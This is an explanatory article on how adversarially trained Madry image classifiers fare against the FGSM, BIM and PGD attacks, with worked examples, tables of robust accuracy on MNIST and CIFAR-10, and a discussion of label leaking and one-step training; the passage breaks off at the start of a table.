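# How adversarially trained Madry models fare against FGSM and BIM attacks, and the limits of adversarial training

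## The attacks and the training method

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. A standard image classifier learns from pictures paired with correct labels and can be very accurate on new pictures of the same kind. But an attacker can usually fool it by altering a picture slightly, often by less than a human viewer would notice. In adversarial training, an attack runs against the network's current state as it learns, and the next update teaches the network to classify the attacked pictures correctly.

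Mądry, Makelov and colleagues presented the best-known version of the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They applied it to MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and invited other researchers to attack the resulting networks. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) found a mistake in the theory behind this kind of training but still called it the gold standard. A "Madry model" is any network trained by this recipe, and a "released" Madry model is one that the group itself published.

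### Budgets, norms and robust accuracy

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could swap a picture of a 3 for a picture of a 7. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and stating it requires a measure of the change's size. Take a change that raises one pixel by 0.1, lowers another by 0.1 and raises a third by 0.1. Its ℓ∞ size, the largest change to any single pixel, is 0.1. Its ℓ2 size, the Euclidean length, is about 0.17. Its ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.3, and its ℓ0 size, the number of changed pixels, is 3. These measures can differ much more in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a change of 0.3 to every one of them has an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 but an ℓ2 size of 8.4.

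Mądry and colleagues worked mostly with ℓ∞. They set ε to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and to 8 on CIFAR-10, where values run from 0 to 255, which is about 3% of the range. The MNIST limit is generous, since they point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and uses them to compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, which often works because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against both kinds of attack. For the transfer attacks, they built examples on an independently trained copy, a copy trained only on clean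 images, and a model with a different architecture.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. None of the attacks below is certain to find an adversarial example where one exists, so a robust accuracy of 90% means only that the attack used failed on 90% of the inputs. A perfect attack would give the same figure or a lower one, and much of the dispute about Madry models is about how much lower.

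### FGSM, BIM and PGD

All three attacks work on the loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. For classifiers, the loss is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and a white-box attacker can compute it in a single backward pass.

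The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is due to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They suspected that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. So they replaced the loss by its straight-line approximation at x and solved for the best change within an ℓ∞ budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel, regardless of the gradient's size.

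Suppose the loss is linear in three pixels, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and ε is 0.1. FGSM follows the signs of the weights, so it changes the pixels by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and the loss rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. No permitted change raises the loss more, because each pixel can add at most 0.1 times the size of its weight. In general, the gain on a linear loss is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. With n inputs and weights of average size m, this equals εmn, so the gain grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial examples exist. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of a linear (softmax) classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

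Real networks are not linear across the whole budget, so one long step can overshoot. For example, if changing a single pixel by δ changes the loss by 4δ − 20δ², with |δ| at most 0.2, the slope at the original value is 4. Because the slope is positive, FGSM uses the full budget and moves to δ = 0.2, where the change in the loss is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and look at the slope again after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed exactly this and called it the basic iterative method, BIM:

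x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size. Clipping moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid pixel range, to the nearest permitted value. On the one-pixel loss with steps of 0.05, BIM moves to 0.05, where the slope is still 2, and then to 0.1, where the slope is zero and it stops. The gain there is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, the maximum for this loss.

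For BIM, Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 (out of 255) at every step and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8. They compared the two attacks on Inception v3, an ordinarily trained classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but did almost no further damage until ε reached 32. BIM did more damage than FGSM at every ε below about 48. Above that, FGSM caught up, but only by adding so much noise that people could no longer recognise the images either.

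Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the general name in optimisation for stepping along a gradient and then projecting back onto a permitted set. Mądry and colleagues used it under ℓ∞ with this update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for the projection. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is clipping, so PGD uses the same update as BIM, a sign step followed by clipping. The two attacks then differ only in their starting point, which is the original input for BIM and a random point within the budget for PGD.

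However, the names BIM and PGD are used loosely. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), the notes to a lecture Mądry gave at MIT, starts PGD from the original input, which makes it BIM. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, says the field's name for the attack is wrong, and distinguishes a version that steps along the gradient itself from the sign version that practitioners prefer. Under ℓ∞ this is mostly a matter of naming. Under ℓ2 it can matter a lot, because the natural step follows the gradient's direction, and a programmer must decide whether to rescale the gradient to a fixed length first. Without rescaling, the attack hardly moves wherever the loss is nearly flat. Two programs called "BIM" and "PGD" may therefore differ in whether they rescale the gradient as well as in their starting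 points.

The random start slightly reduces PGD's gain on the one-pixel loss. From a start at −0.13, PGD with steps of 0.05 climbs to 0.07 and then alternates between 0.07 and 0.12, gaining 0.18 or 0.19, compared with 0.2 for BIM. The random start helps on a loss that changes by 20δ², where the slope at the original value is exactly zero. BIM never moves from that value, while PGD, from almost any start, reaches one edge of the budget and gains 0.8. According to *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), the random start was also critical for the variety of examples that the network trains on, since FGSM in its original form produces the same perturbation every time for a given network and image.

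### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of training as one problem:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization finds the permitted change to each example that increases the loss the most. The outer minimization then chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Madry's group traces problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

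The formula is attractive because it does not depend on a particular attack. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted change fools the network, including changes produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. Earlier work also fits the formula. FGSM, BIM and PGD all approximate the inner maximum, some more roughly than others. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples, and the adversarial half of that mixture is the min-max problem with a linear approximation in place of the true loss.

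Training alternates between the two levels. The program draws a batch of images and runs PGD on each of them against the current network, with 40 steps of size 0.01 for MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the attacked images, keeping the correct labels, and takes an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image on each pass through the data, because the next pass would start from a new random point anyway. Even so, a CIFAR-10 update needs eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

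The guarantee applies to the true inner maximum, but PGD finds only a lower bound on it. If PGD misses the worst points, the training loss can be very low while ρ(θ) stays high.

### Danskin's theorem and the outer step

The parameters affect the worst-case loss directly, by changing the loss at the attacked image, and indirectly, by changing which perturbation is worst. The training step accounts only for the direct effect, because it treats the perturbation as fixed and differentiates the loss at that point. It is not obvious that ignoring the indirect effect is valid.

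Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the gradient of a maximum can be computed by holding the worst perturbation fixed. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of g(θ, δ) over a closed and bounded set of δ. Suppose that g is differentiable in θ, that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ, and that exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then the gradient of φ at θ equals the gradient of g with respect to θ at δ*. The change in the worst perturbation can be ignored because a small change in θ shifts it only slightly, and a slight shift away from a maximum doesn't change g to first order.

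The three-pixel loss provides a check. If the weights are the parameters, the worst-case gain is 0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|), and its gradient at (2, −1, 0.5) is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Fixing the perturbation at the FGSM choice, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and differentiating the linear gain with respect to the weights gives the same vector.

The conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks. Common components such as ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and max-pooling (which passes on only the largest of several values) put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds only an approximate, local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives this as the reason the theorem does not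 strictly apply. The group answers that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller region around it, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This argument holds for the smaller region but does not cover the rest of the perturbation budget.

Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any single worst perturbation must lower the worst-case loss φ. This can fail when several perturbations tie for worst, because the rate at which φ changes in any direction is then the largest of the rates that the tied perturbations give separately. Latorre and colleagues produced a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss however small the learning rate. Cevher, a member of that group, teaches a one-line version. The maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |x|, and at x = 0 every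 δ ties. At δ = 1 the gradient with respect to x is 1, so the recommended step is towards negative x, which increases |x|. The original proof establishes that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and wrongly infers that it must fall in the opposite direction, whereas |x| rises from zero in both directions.

None of this has done much harm in practice, and the outer step is best regarded as a heuristic that has worked well. The adversarial training loss fell steadily in the group's runs on both datasets. Latorre and colleagues built a procedure that computes a true descent direction, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But PGD training did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling signals inside a network. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

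### Is PGD the strongest gradient attack?

A failure in the inner step would be harder to notice. The loss has many separate peaks as the input varies, so one would expect a simple hill-climbing method to get stuck on low ones. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting PGD from many random points. In sets of 20 runs around the same image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at fairly similar values after a few steps. They then took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD 100,000 times on each, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

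The runs ended at different peaks. The end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles close to 90 degrees from the original image, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. There seem, then, to be a great many peaks of nearly equal height. The group therefore conjectured that PGD is, in effect, a "universal" first-order attack, meaning that no other method that relies only on gradients of the loss will find significantly higher peaks. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all such methods. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against opponents with limited computing power.

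This is an unproven conjecture about gradient attacks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could have isolated, much higher peaks that PGD does not find. They also tested only ten images, though they ran PGD 100,000 times on each. More important, all the runs on an image used the same network's gradients. If those gradients were misleading (a condition known as gradient masking), every run could fail in the same way, and the final losses might still cluster as tightly.

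A correct prediction can also have a higher loss than a wrong one. Cevher gives an example with four classes. Suppose the correct class is "dog". If the network assigns 0.49 to dog and 0.51 to cat, it is wrong, and the cross-entropy is about 0.71. If it assigns 0.26 to dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 to the other three, it is right, but the cross-entropy is about 1.35. Maximising cross-entropy therefore selects a perturbation that produces the second output over one that produces the first, even though the second does not fool the network. Even if PGD always reached the highest loss available, another attack might fool the network more often, such as one that directly maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one.

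Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that Madry models fit their gradients to the particulars of PGD and are less robust to FGSM and BIM as a result. If they are right, accuracy under PGD overstates how well these models withstand the two older attacks, one of which, FGSM, takes only a single step.

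## Measured accuracy of Madry models under FGSM and iterative attacks

If Khoury and Hadfield-Menell are right, a Madry model should be less accurate under FGSM and BIM than under PGD. Mądry and colleagues had already measured accuracy under FGSM and PGD in their 2017 paper, and other groups later added BIM. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below use the same perturbation budget as in training, which is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

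### The original measurements

The MNIST network is small, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet, a common deep design, with its layers made ten times wider. Each test set has 10,000 images. The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly under white-box attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
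| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD on the CW loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

In the rows with 20 starts, an attack on an image counts as successful if any of the 20 runs fools the model. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, measures the margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class.

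Without adversarial training, the same MNIST design correctly classifies 99.2% of clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM. The wide CIFAR-10 network, also without adversarial training, falls from 95.2% on clean images to 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points and raises accuracy under 20-step PGD by about 42 points.

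FGSM is the weakest attack in both columns, the opposite of what the objection implies. But it still raises the network's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.7% to 43.9%. That increase of about 31 points is three quarters of the accuracy lost under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, FGSM lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, a third of the drop under the strongest PGD attack.

Accuracy falls when the attack uses more steps or more starts. On MNIST, going from 40 steps to 100 lowers it by 1.4 points, and going from one start to 20 lowers it by 2.8 points. The second drop is small for 20 times as many runs. If each run had an independent 6.8% chance of fooling the network on any given image, 20 runs would leave it right on only about 24% of images. It was right on 90.4%, so the runs must mostly succeed and fail on the same images.

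Cevher worries that maximising the cross-entropy can lead an attack away from a wrong answer. The attack in the CW row uses the margin loss instead, and it lowered accuracy slightly less than the cross-entropy attack on both datasets. Cevher's example is valid, but the problem doesn't seem to have weakened PGD much on these networks.

Madry and colleagues also tried a version of FGSM that first moves the image a small random distance. This strengthened the attack on the ordinarily trained wide network, cutting accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%, but weakened it on the Madry model, where accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.3%. So the gradient at the original image was more effective for attacking the Madry model than the gradient at a random point nearby.

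The group plotted the loss for five CIFAR-10 images along straight lines from each original to its FGSM and PGD versions. The FGSM direction sometimes raised the loss faster than the PGD direction close to the original, as expected of an attack that follows the local slope. But the PGD example always had the higher loss at the edge of the perturbation budget.

### Why the MNIST figures are so high

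MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a defender can use a simple threshold. Suppose a network's first layer sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, but neither change crosses the threshold. Only grey pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip.

Adversarial training produced something close to this without anyone designing it in. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their MNIST network, they saw that only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer had any effect, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight. The layer therefore passes on three copies of the image, each with a different brightness threshold.

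Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured how well thresholding works without adversarial training. They trained an ordinary network on images rounded to pure black and white, and rounded the test images too. Its accuracy was 77% under FGSM and 70% under BIM, compared with 4% and 0% without rounding. But when Mądry's group built their network's techniques in by hand, a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Thresholding thus explains a good part of the MNIST result, but not all of it. CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut, so its figures are probably the better guide to what adversarial training achieves on photographs.

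### Independent tests with BIM

The original tables do not report accuracy under BIM. Under ℓ∞, BIM is PGD started from the original image, so accuracy under the two attacks should be similar. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) implements 15 attacks but omits PGD for this reason. Some of the independent tests use a released network, the same one Mądry's group measured. Others retrain a copy by the same recipe, and its architecture and training details may differ from the original's.

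Dong and colleagues tested the released CIFAR-10 network and measured 56.0% accuracy under FGSM, almost exactly the original figure, and 48.3% under 20-step BIM. They also searched for the smallest change that let each attack fool the network on each image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.030 for BIM and 0.039 for FGSM, so FGSM typically needs a change about 30% larger.

On the released MNIST network, Schott and colleagues found 93% accuracy under FGSM and 90% under BIM. Their FGSM result is below the original 95.6%, probably because their software tried shorter steps as well as the full one to find the smallest successful change, and a shorter step can succeed where the full step overshoots.

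Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) compare BIM and PGD most directly, in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*. They retrained all their networks, some on BIM examples and some on PGD examples, and attacked each with FGSM, BIM and PGD. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network scored 97.0% under FGSM, 94.0% under BIM and 94.3% under PGD. The BIM-trained network scored 96.6%, 93.8% and 94.2%. On CIFAR-10, both networks scored about 56% under FGSM and between 46.7% and 46.8% under BIM and PGD. On these two datasets, using BIM instead of PGD for training or testing made little difference to accuracy.

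Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, is an exception. With a budget of 0.2, the PGD-trained network scored 69.7% under PGD but 64.6% under BIM, so accuracy under PGD overstated its robustness by at least 5 points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell predicted a difference in this direction. The BIM-trained network had a gap of only 0.9 points and was more accurate under all three attacks. FGSM was still the weakest attack on both networks.

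The training settings may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues found that PGD training on Fashion-MNIST could produce a much worse network when the steps were small. Thirty steps of ε/30 add up to a distance of only ε, while the permitted range for each pixel is 2ε wide, so a run that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. They suspected that the random start sometimes adds a perturbation that the later steps fail to undo, but left the question open. One network on one dataset is weak evidence for a general flaw in PGD training, but it is a good reason to run BIM as well as PGD, since doing so takes little extra computation.

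The same group measured how much stronger an attack becomes when its perturbation budget is divided into more, smaller steps. Against BIM-trained networks on all three datasets, the error rate under BIM levelled off at about five steps. This fits the original CIFAR-10 figures, where the network's accuracy fell 6 points when the attack went from one step to 7, and another 4 points when it went from 7 to 20.

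Other tests of Madry models gave mostly similar results. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that Madry's networks scored 96.0% on MNIST and 47.7% on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of iterated FGSM (another name for BIM). *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports 45.73% under 20-step PGD in a rerun of the Madry group's public CIFAR-10 test. The original code gave 45.72%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

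Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, report less typical figures. Their accuracies for the released MNIST network are unremarkable under FGSM (97.5%) and PGD (93.7%), but they also give 97.7% under MIM, a version of BIM with momentum, where Schott and colleagues found 90%. Since this iterative attack did less damage than FGSM, it was probably badly tuned. For CIFAR-10 they give only 32.9% under 100-step PGD, about 13 points below every 20-step result. The extra steps are unlikely to explain this, because in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), going from 20 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of a similar network by just 1.5 points. Something else about the set-up must have differed, so the figure is best treated as an outlier.

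| Test | Network | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | |
| Schott and colleagues | released | 93% | 90% | – |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | released | 97.5% | – | 93.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | retrained | 97.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Dong and colleagues | released | 56.0% | 48.3% | – |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | released | – | – | 32.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | retrained | 56.1% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

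Measured accuracy under FGSM for the same released MNIST network ranges from 93% to 97.5%, a wider spread than the gap between FGSM and single-start PGD in the original paper. Comparing attacks within one test is therefore safer than comparing them across tests. In each test that ran FGSM alongside BIM or PGD, FGSM lowered accuracy less.

### Transfer attacks

In tests by Mądry and colleagues, transfer attacks reduced accuracy less than white-box attacks did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.0% under FGSM and 64.2% under 7-step PGD when the examples came from an independently trained Madry model, compared with 56.1% and 50.0% under white-box attacks. When the examples came from a copy trained only on clean images, accuracy was 85.6% and 86.0%, barely below the clean accuracy of 87.3%. On MNIST, no transfer attack reduced accuracy below 95.4%.

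Transfer attacks are weaker because the attacker follows the gradient of a different network. With the linear loss from the previous section, which has weights (2, −1, 0.5), FGSM with a budget of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.35. An attacker who uses a substitute with weights (2, 1, 0.5) gets the wrong sign for the second pixel, so the attack raises the loss by 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, less than half as much.

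The gradients of real networks differ in direction in the same way. The group trained pairs of MNIST networks from different random starting weights and measured the angles between their gradients on the same images. The gradients were somewhat aligned for ordinarily trained pairs but much less aligned for pairs trained on FGSM examples, and transferred examples did less harm to the FGSM-trained pairs. In these networks, the loss also began to rise later along a transferred perturbation and rose more slowly.

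The CIFAR-10 figures from Mądry and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that larger networks also resist transferred attacks better. On 7-step PGD examples from an independent copy, the wide Madry model scored 64.2% and a narrower one 57.7%. The wide model was also more accurate on clean images, at 87.3% compared with 79.4%. Each kept about 73% of its clean accuracy, so the extra width seems to have improved accuracy in general rather than resistance to transfer.

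The source network matters more than the choice of attack. Dong and colleagues attacked the released CIFAR-10 network with examples from a network trained by TRADES, the variant of adversarial training introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They chose TRADES for the source network because examples from less robust networks rarely transferred to a Madry model. The attacked network's accuracy was between 70.0% and 71.3% under four different attacks, including FGSM and BIM.

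FGSM sometimes transfers slightly better than PGD. On MNIST, the Madry model's accuracy was 95.4% on FGSM examples from a network with a different architecture and 96.4% on PGD examples from the same network. An iterative attack has more opportunity to adapt to quirks of the source network that the target doesn't share. Dong and colleagues suggest the same explanation for BIM's poor transfer on ImageNet, saying its examples can "overfit" the source network. The CW attack lost even more strength in transfer, leaving accuracy at 78.7% on CIFAR-10, though it was nearly as strong as PGD when run directly on the target. The basic CW loss stops improving once a wrong class scores highest, so the attack may stop just past the source network's decision boundary and short of the target's.

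These transfer results matter for an attacker who cannot obtain the model. They are weak evidence of the model's robustness, because a white-box attacker can lower its accuracy further. A transfer attack is informative when it lowers accuracy more than the white-box version does, since the network's own gradients must then be a poor guide for the attack. This happened with the ordinarily trained wide network, whose accuracy was 21.3% on FGSM examples from an independent copy and 32.7% on FGSM examples from the network itself. It did not happen with the Madry models on CIFAR-10.

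### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Accuracy under an attack measures only how often that attack failed. It is therefore an upper bound on the share of robust images, meaning those that the network classifies correctly after every permitted change.

Adding attacks can only lower the upper bound on accuracy, provided that an image counts as misclassified when any attack succeeds. Schott and colleagues combined attacks this way on the released MNIST network. Each ℓ∞ attack alone left at least 89% of the images correctly classified, but together the attacks left 88%, so different attacks worked on different images. A lower bound requires a proof. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, training methods with such proofs in 2018 typically covered only small changes, such as 0.1 on MNIST.

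FGSM gives a particularly loose bound because it tests only one point for each image. That point is a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel has moved by the full ε. With 784 pixels, the region has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, as well as all the points between them. A network can score well under FGSM by classifying the one tested corner correctly, even if it misclassifies many of the others.

Testing only with FGSM can hide a large difference between defences. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the released Madry model and adaptive diversity promoting, a defence that combines three networks trained to make different errors, both scored 56.0% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM. Under BIM, the Madry model scored 48.3% and the combined networks scored 12.2%.

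*ReabsNet* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger gap between accuracy under FGSM and under an iterative attack on MNIST. The network used defensive distillation, which trains a network on softened class probabilities from another network. Its accuracy was 99.8% under FGSM and zero under DeepFool, which moves an input in repeated steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The comparison set no limit on the size of the changes, so the zero partly reflects DeepFool's freedom to make larger ones. Still, one could not have predicted the network's failure from its FGSM score.

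One reported FGSM accuracy was far too high. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.7. That budget is large enough for the grey-square attack mentioned earlier. The network must give all the grey squares the same label, so on ten equally common classes it can be right only about 10% of the time.

### What researchers use now

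All of these measurements of Madry models date from 2017 to 2020 and cover early networks and early attacks. FGSM is now mostly reported as a baseline alongside stronger attacks. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, a newly trained wide ResNet had 61.4% accuracy under FGSM, 55.7% under 20-step PGD, 54.5% under a CW attack and 54.2% under 100-step PGD. As in 2017, FGSM was the weakest attack and extra PGD steps lowered accuracy further, but this time the CW attack was slightly stronger than 20-step PGD.

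Researchers now usually test new defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. By 2021 it was established enough to attract critics, as in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). Applied researchers still use the older attacks. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) tests the robustness of a facial attribute classifier using only FGSM, BIM and PGD.

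## Training on one-step attacks alone

Some adversarially trained networks resist one attack and fail completely under another, and the clearest cases come from training on FGSM rather than PGD. FGSM training is attractive because each update takes only two gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the parameters, compared with eight in the Madry recipe for CIFAR-10.

For comparison, Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples alone. It classified 90.3% of clean images correctly, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The same design without adversarial training scored 3.5% under PGD, so FGSM training gave no protection against this iterative attack. The failure depends on the perturbation budget, ε. When ε is small, the loss is nearly linear across the permitted region, so FGSM and PGD find similar points and FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

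### Label leaking

Oddly, this network did better under attack than on clean images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported this effect on ImageNet, where an FGSM-trained Inception v3 correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the size of the perturbation. The paper called the effect label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the altered image contains information about that label.

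A two-class linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose its weights are w, and it gives cats positive scores and dogs negative ones. To raise the loss, FGSM must lower every cat's score and raise every dog's, so it subtracts the pattern ε · sign(w) from every cat picture and adds it to every dog picture. A second network could then separate cats from dogs by detecting the pattern alone. The gradients of a deep network vary more from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believed that one-step perturbations were still predictable enough for the network to recognise. Label leaking disappeared when they used an iterative attack. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists its absence as an advantage of PGD training.

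Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the FGSM-trained MNIST classifier from the original FGSM paper. At ε = 0.3, they found 79 cases of label leaking in 10,000 test images. The attack caused more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking before.

Their remedy was an attack that ignores the correct label and takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They trained Inception v3 on batches in which half the images were attacked. They drew each image's budget at random, up to 16 out of 255, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. The table gives the share of images classified correctly, with an attack budget of 16.

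| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The new network was no longer more accurate under the one-step attack than on clean images, and the attack lowered its accuracy by less than four points. But BIM did slightly more damage to it than to the undefended network, so label leaking can't fully explain why one-step training fails.

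*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the correct label, and argues that it is a natural result of one-step training. After such training, the gradients at a clean image and at its FGSM version were slightly negatively correlated for budgets between about 1 and 3 out of 255. This suggests that the loss often rises at the start of the FGSM step but is falling by the end, so the attacked image may be easier to classify than the original.

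### How one-step training weakens the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, developed this idea into a general explanation. The min-max objective requires a low loss at the worst permitted point, whereas FGSM training requires it only at the point FGSM generates, which depends on the network's own gradient at the original image. Training can therefore reach the same low loss either by producing a network with no adversarial examples nearby or by bending the loss surface close to the image so that the gradient there leads FGSM to a harmless point. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

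The one-pixel loss from the first section, 4δ − 20δ² with a budget of 0.2, is a small example. The loss is highest halfway along the FGSM step, but FGSM goes to the far edge, where the loss is the same as at the start, so FGSM training would have nothing to correct.

To test the explanation, Tramèr and colleagues examined the ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had trained on one-step attacks. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack produced on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack produced, compared with 7% on the one-step-trained version. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations also fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average gradient was larger than in the ordinary network, so the loss had not simply become flat.

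The attack also became weaker against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples generated from the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% of those generated from the one-step-trained version. This drop indicates that training weakened the perturbations themselves, rather than only making the network better at withstanding strong ones.

### A random step before FGSM

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM:

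x′ = x + α · sign(z),  x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

Here z is random noise with a separate value for each pixel, and α is smaller than ε. The attack uses part of the allowed perturbation for a random move and the rest for an FGSM step, and it still needs only one gradient computation.

On a linear loss, the random step would weaken the attack. It gains nothing on average, so with α = ε/2 the attack raises the loss by half as much as FGSM. On the three-pixel loss with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, the average increase is 0.175 instead of 0.35. If the random step makes the attack stronger, the gradient at the original image must poorly predict how the loss changes nearby.

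Tramèr and colleagues tried this on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/256, using the version of each attack that steps towards the least likely class. The table gives error rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception ResNet v2, one-step training |
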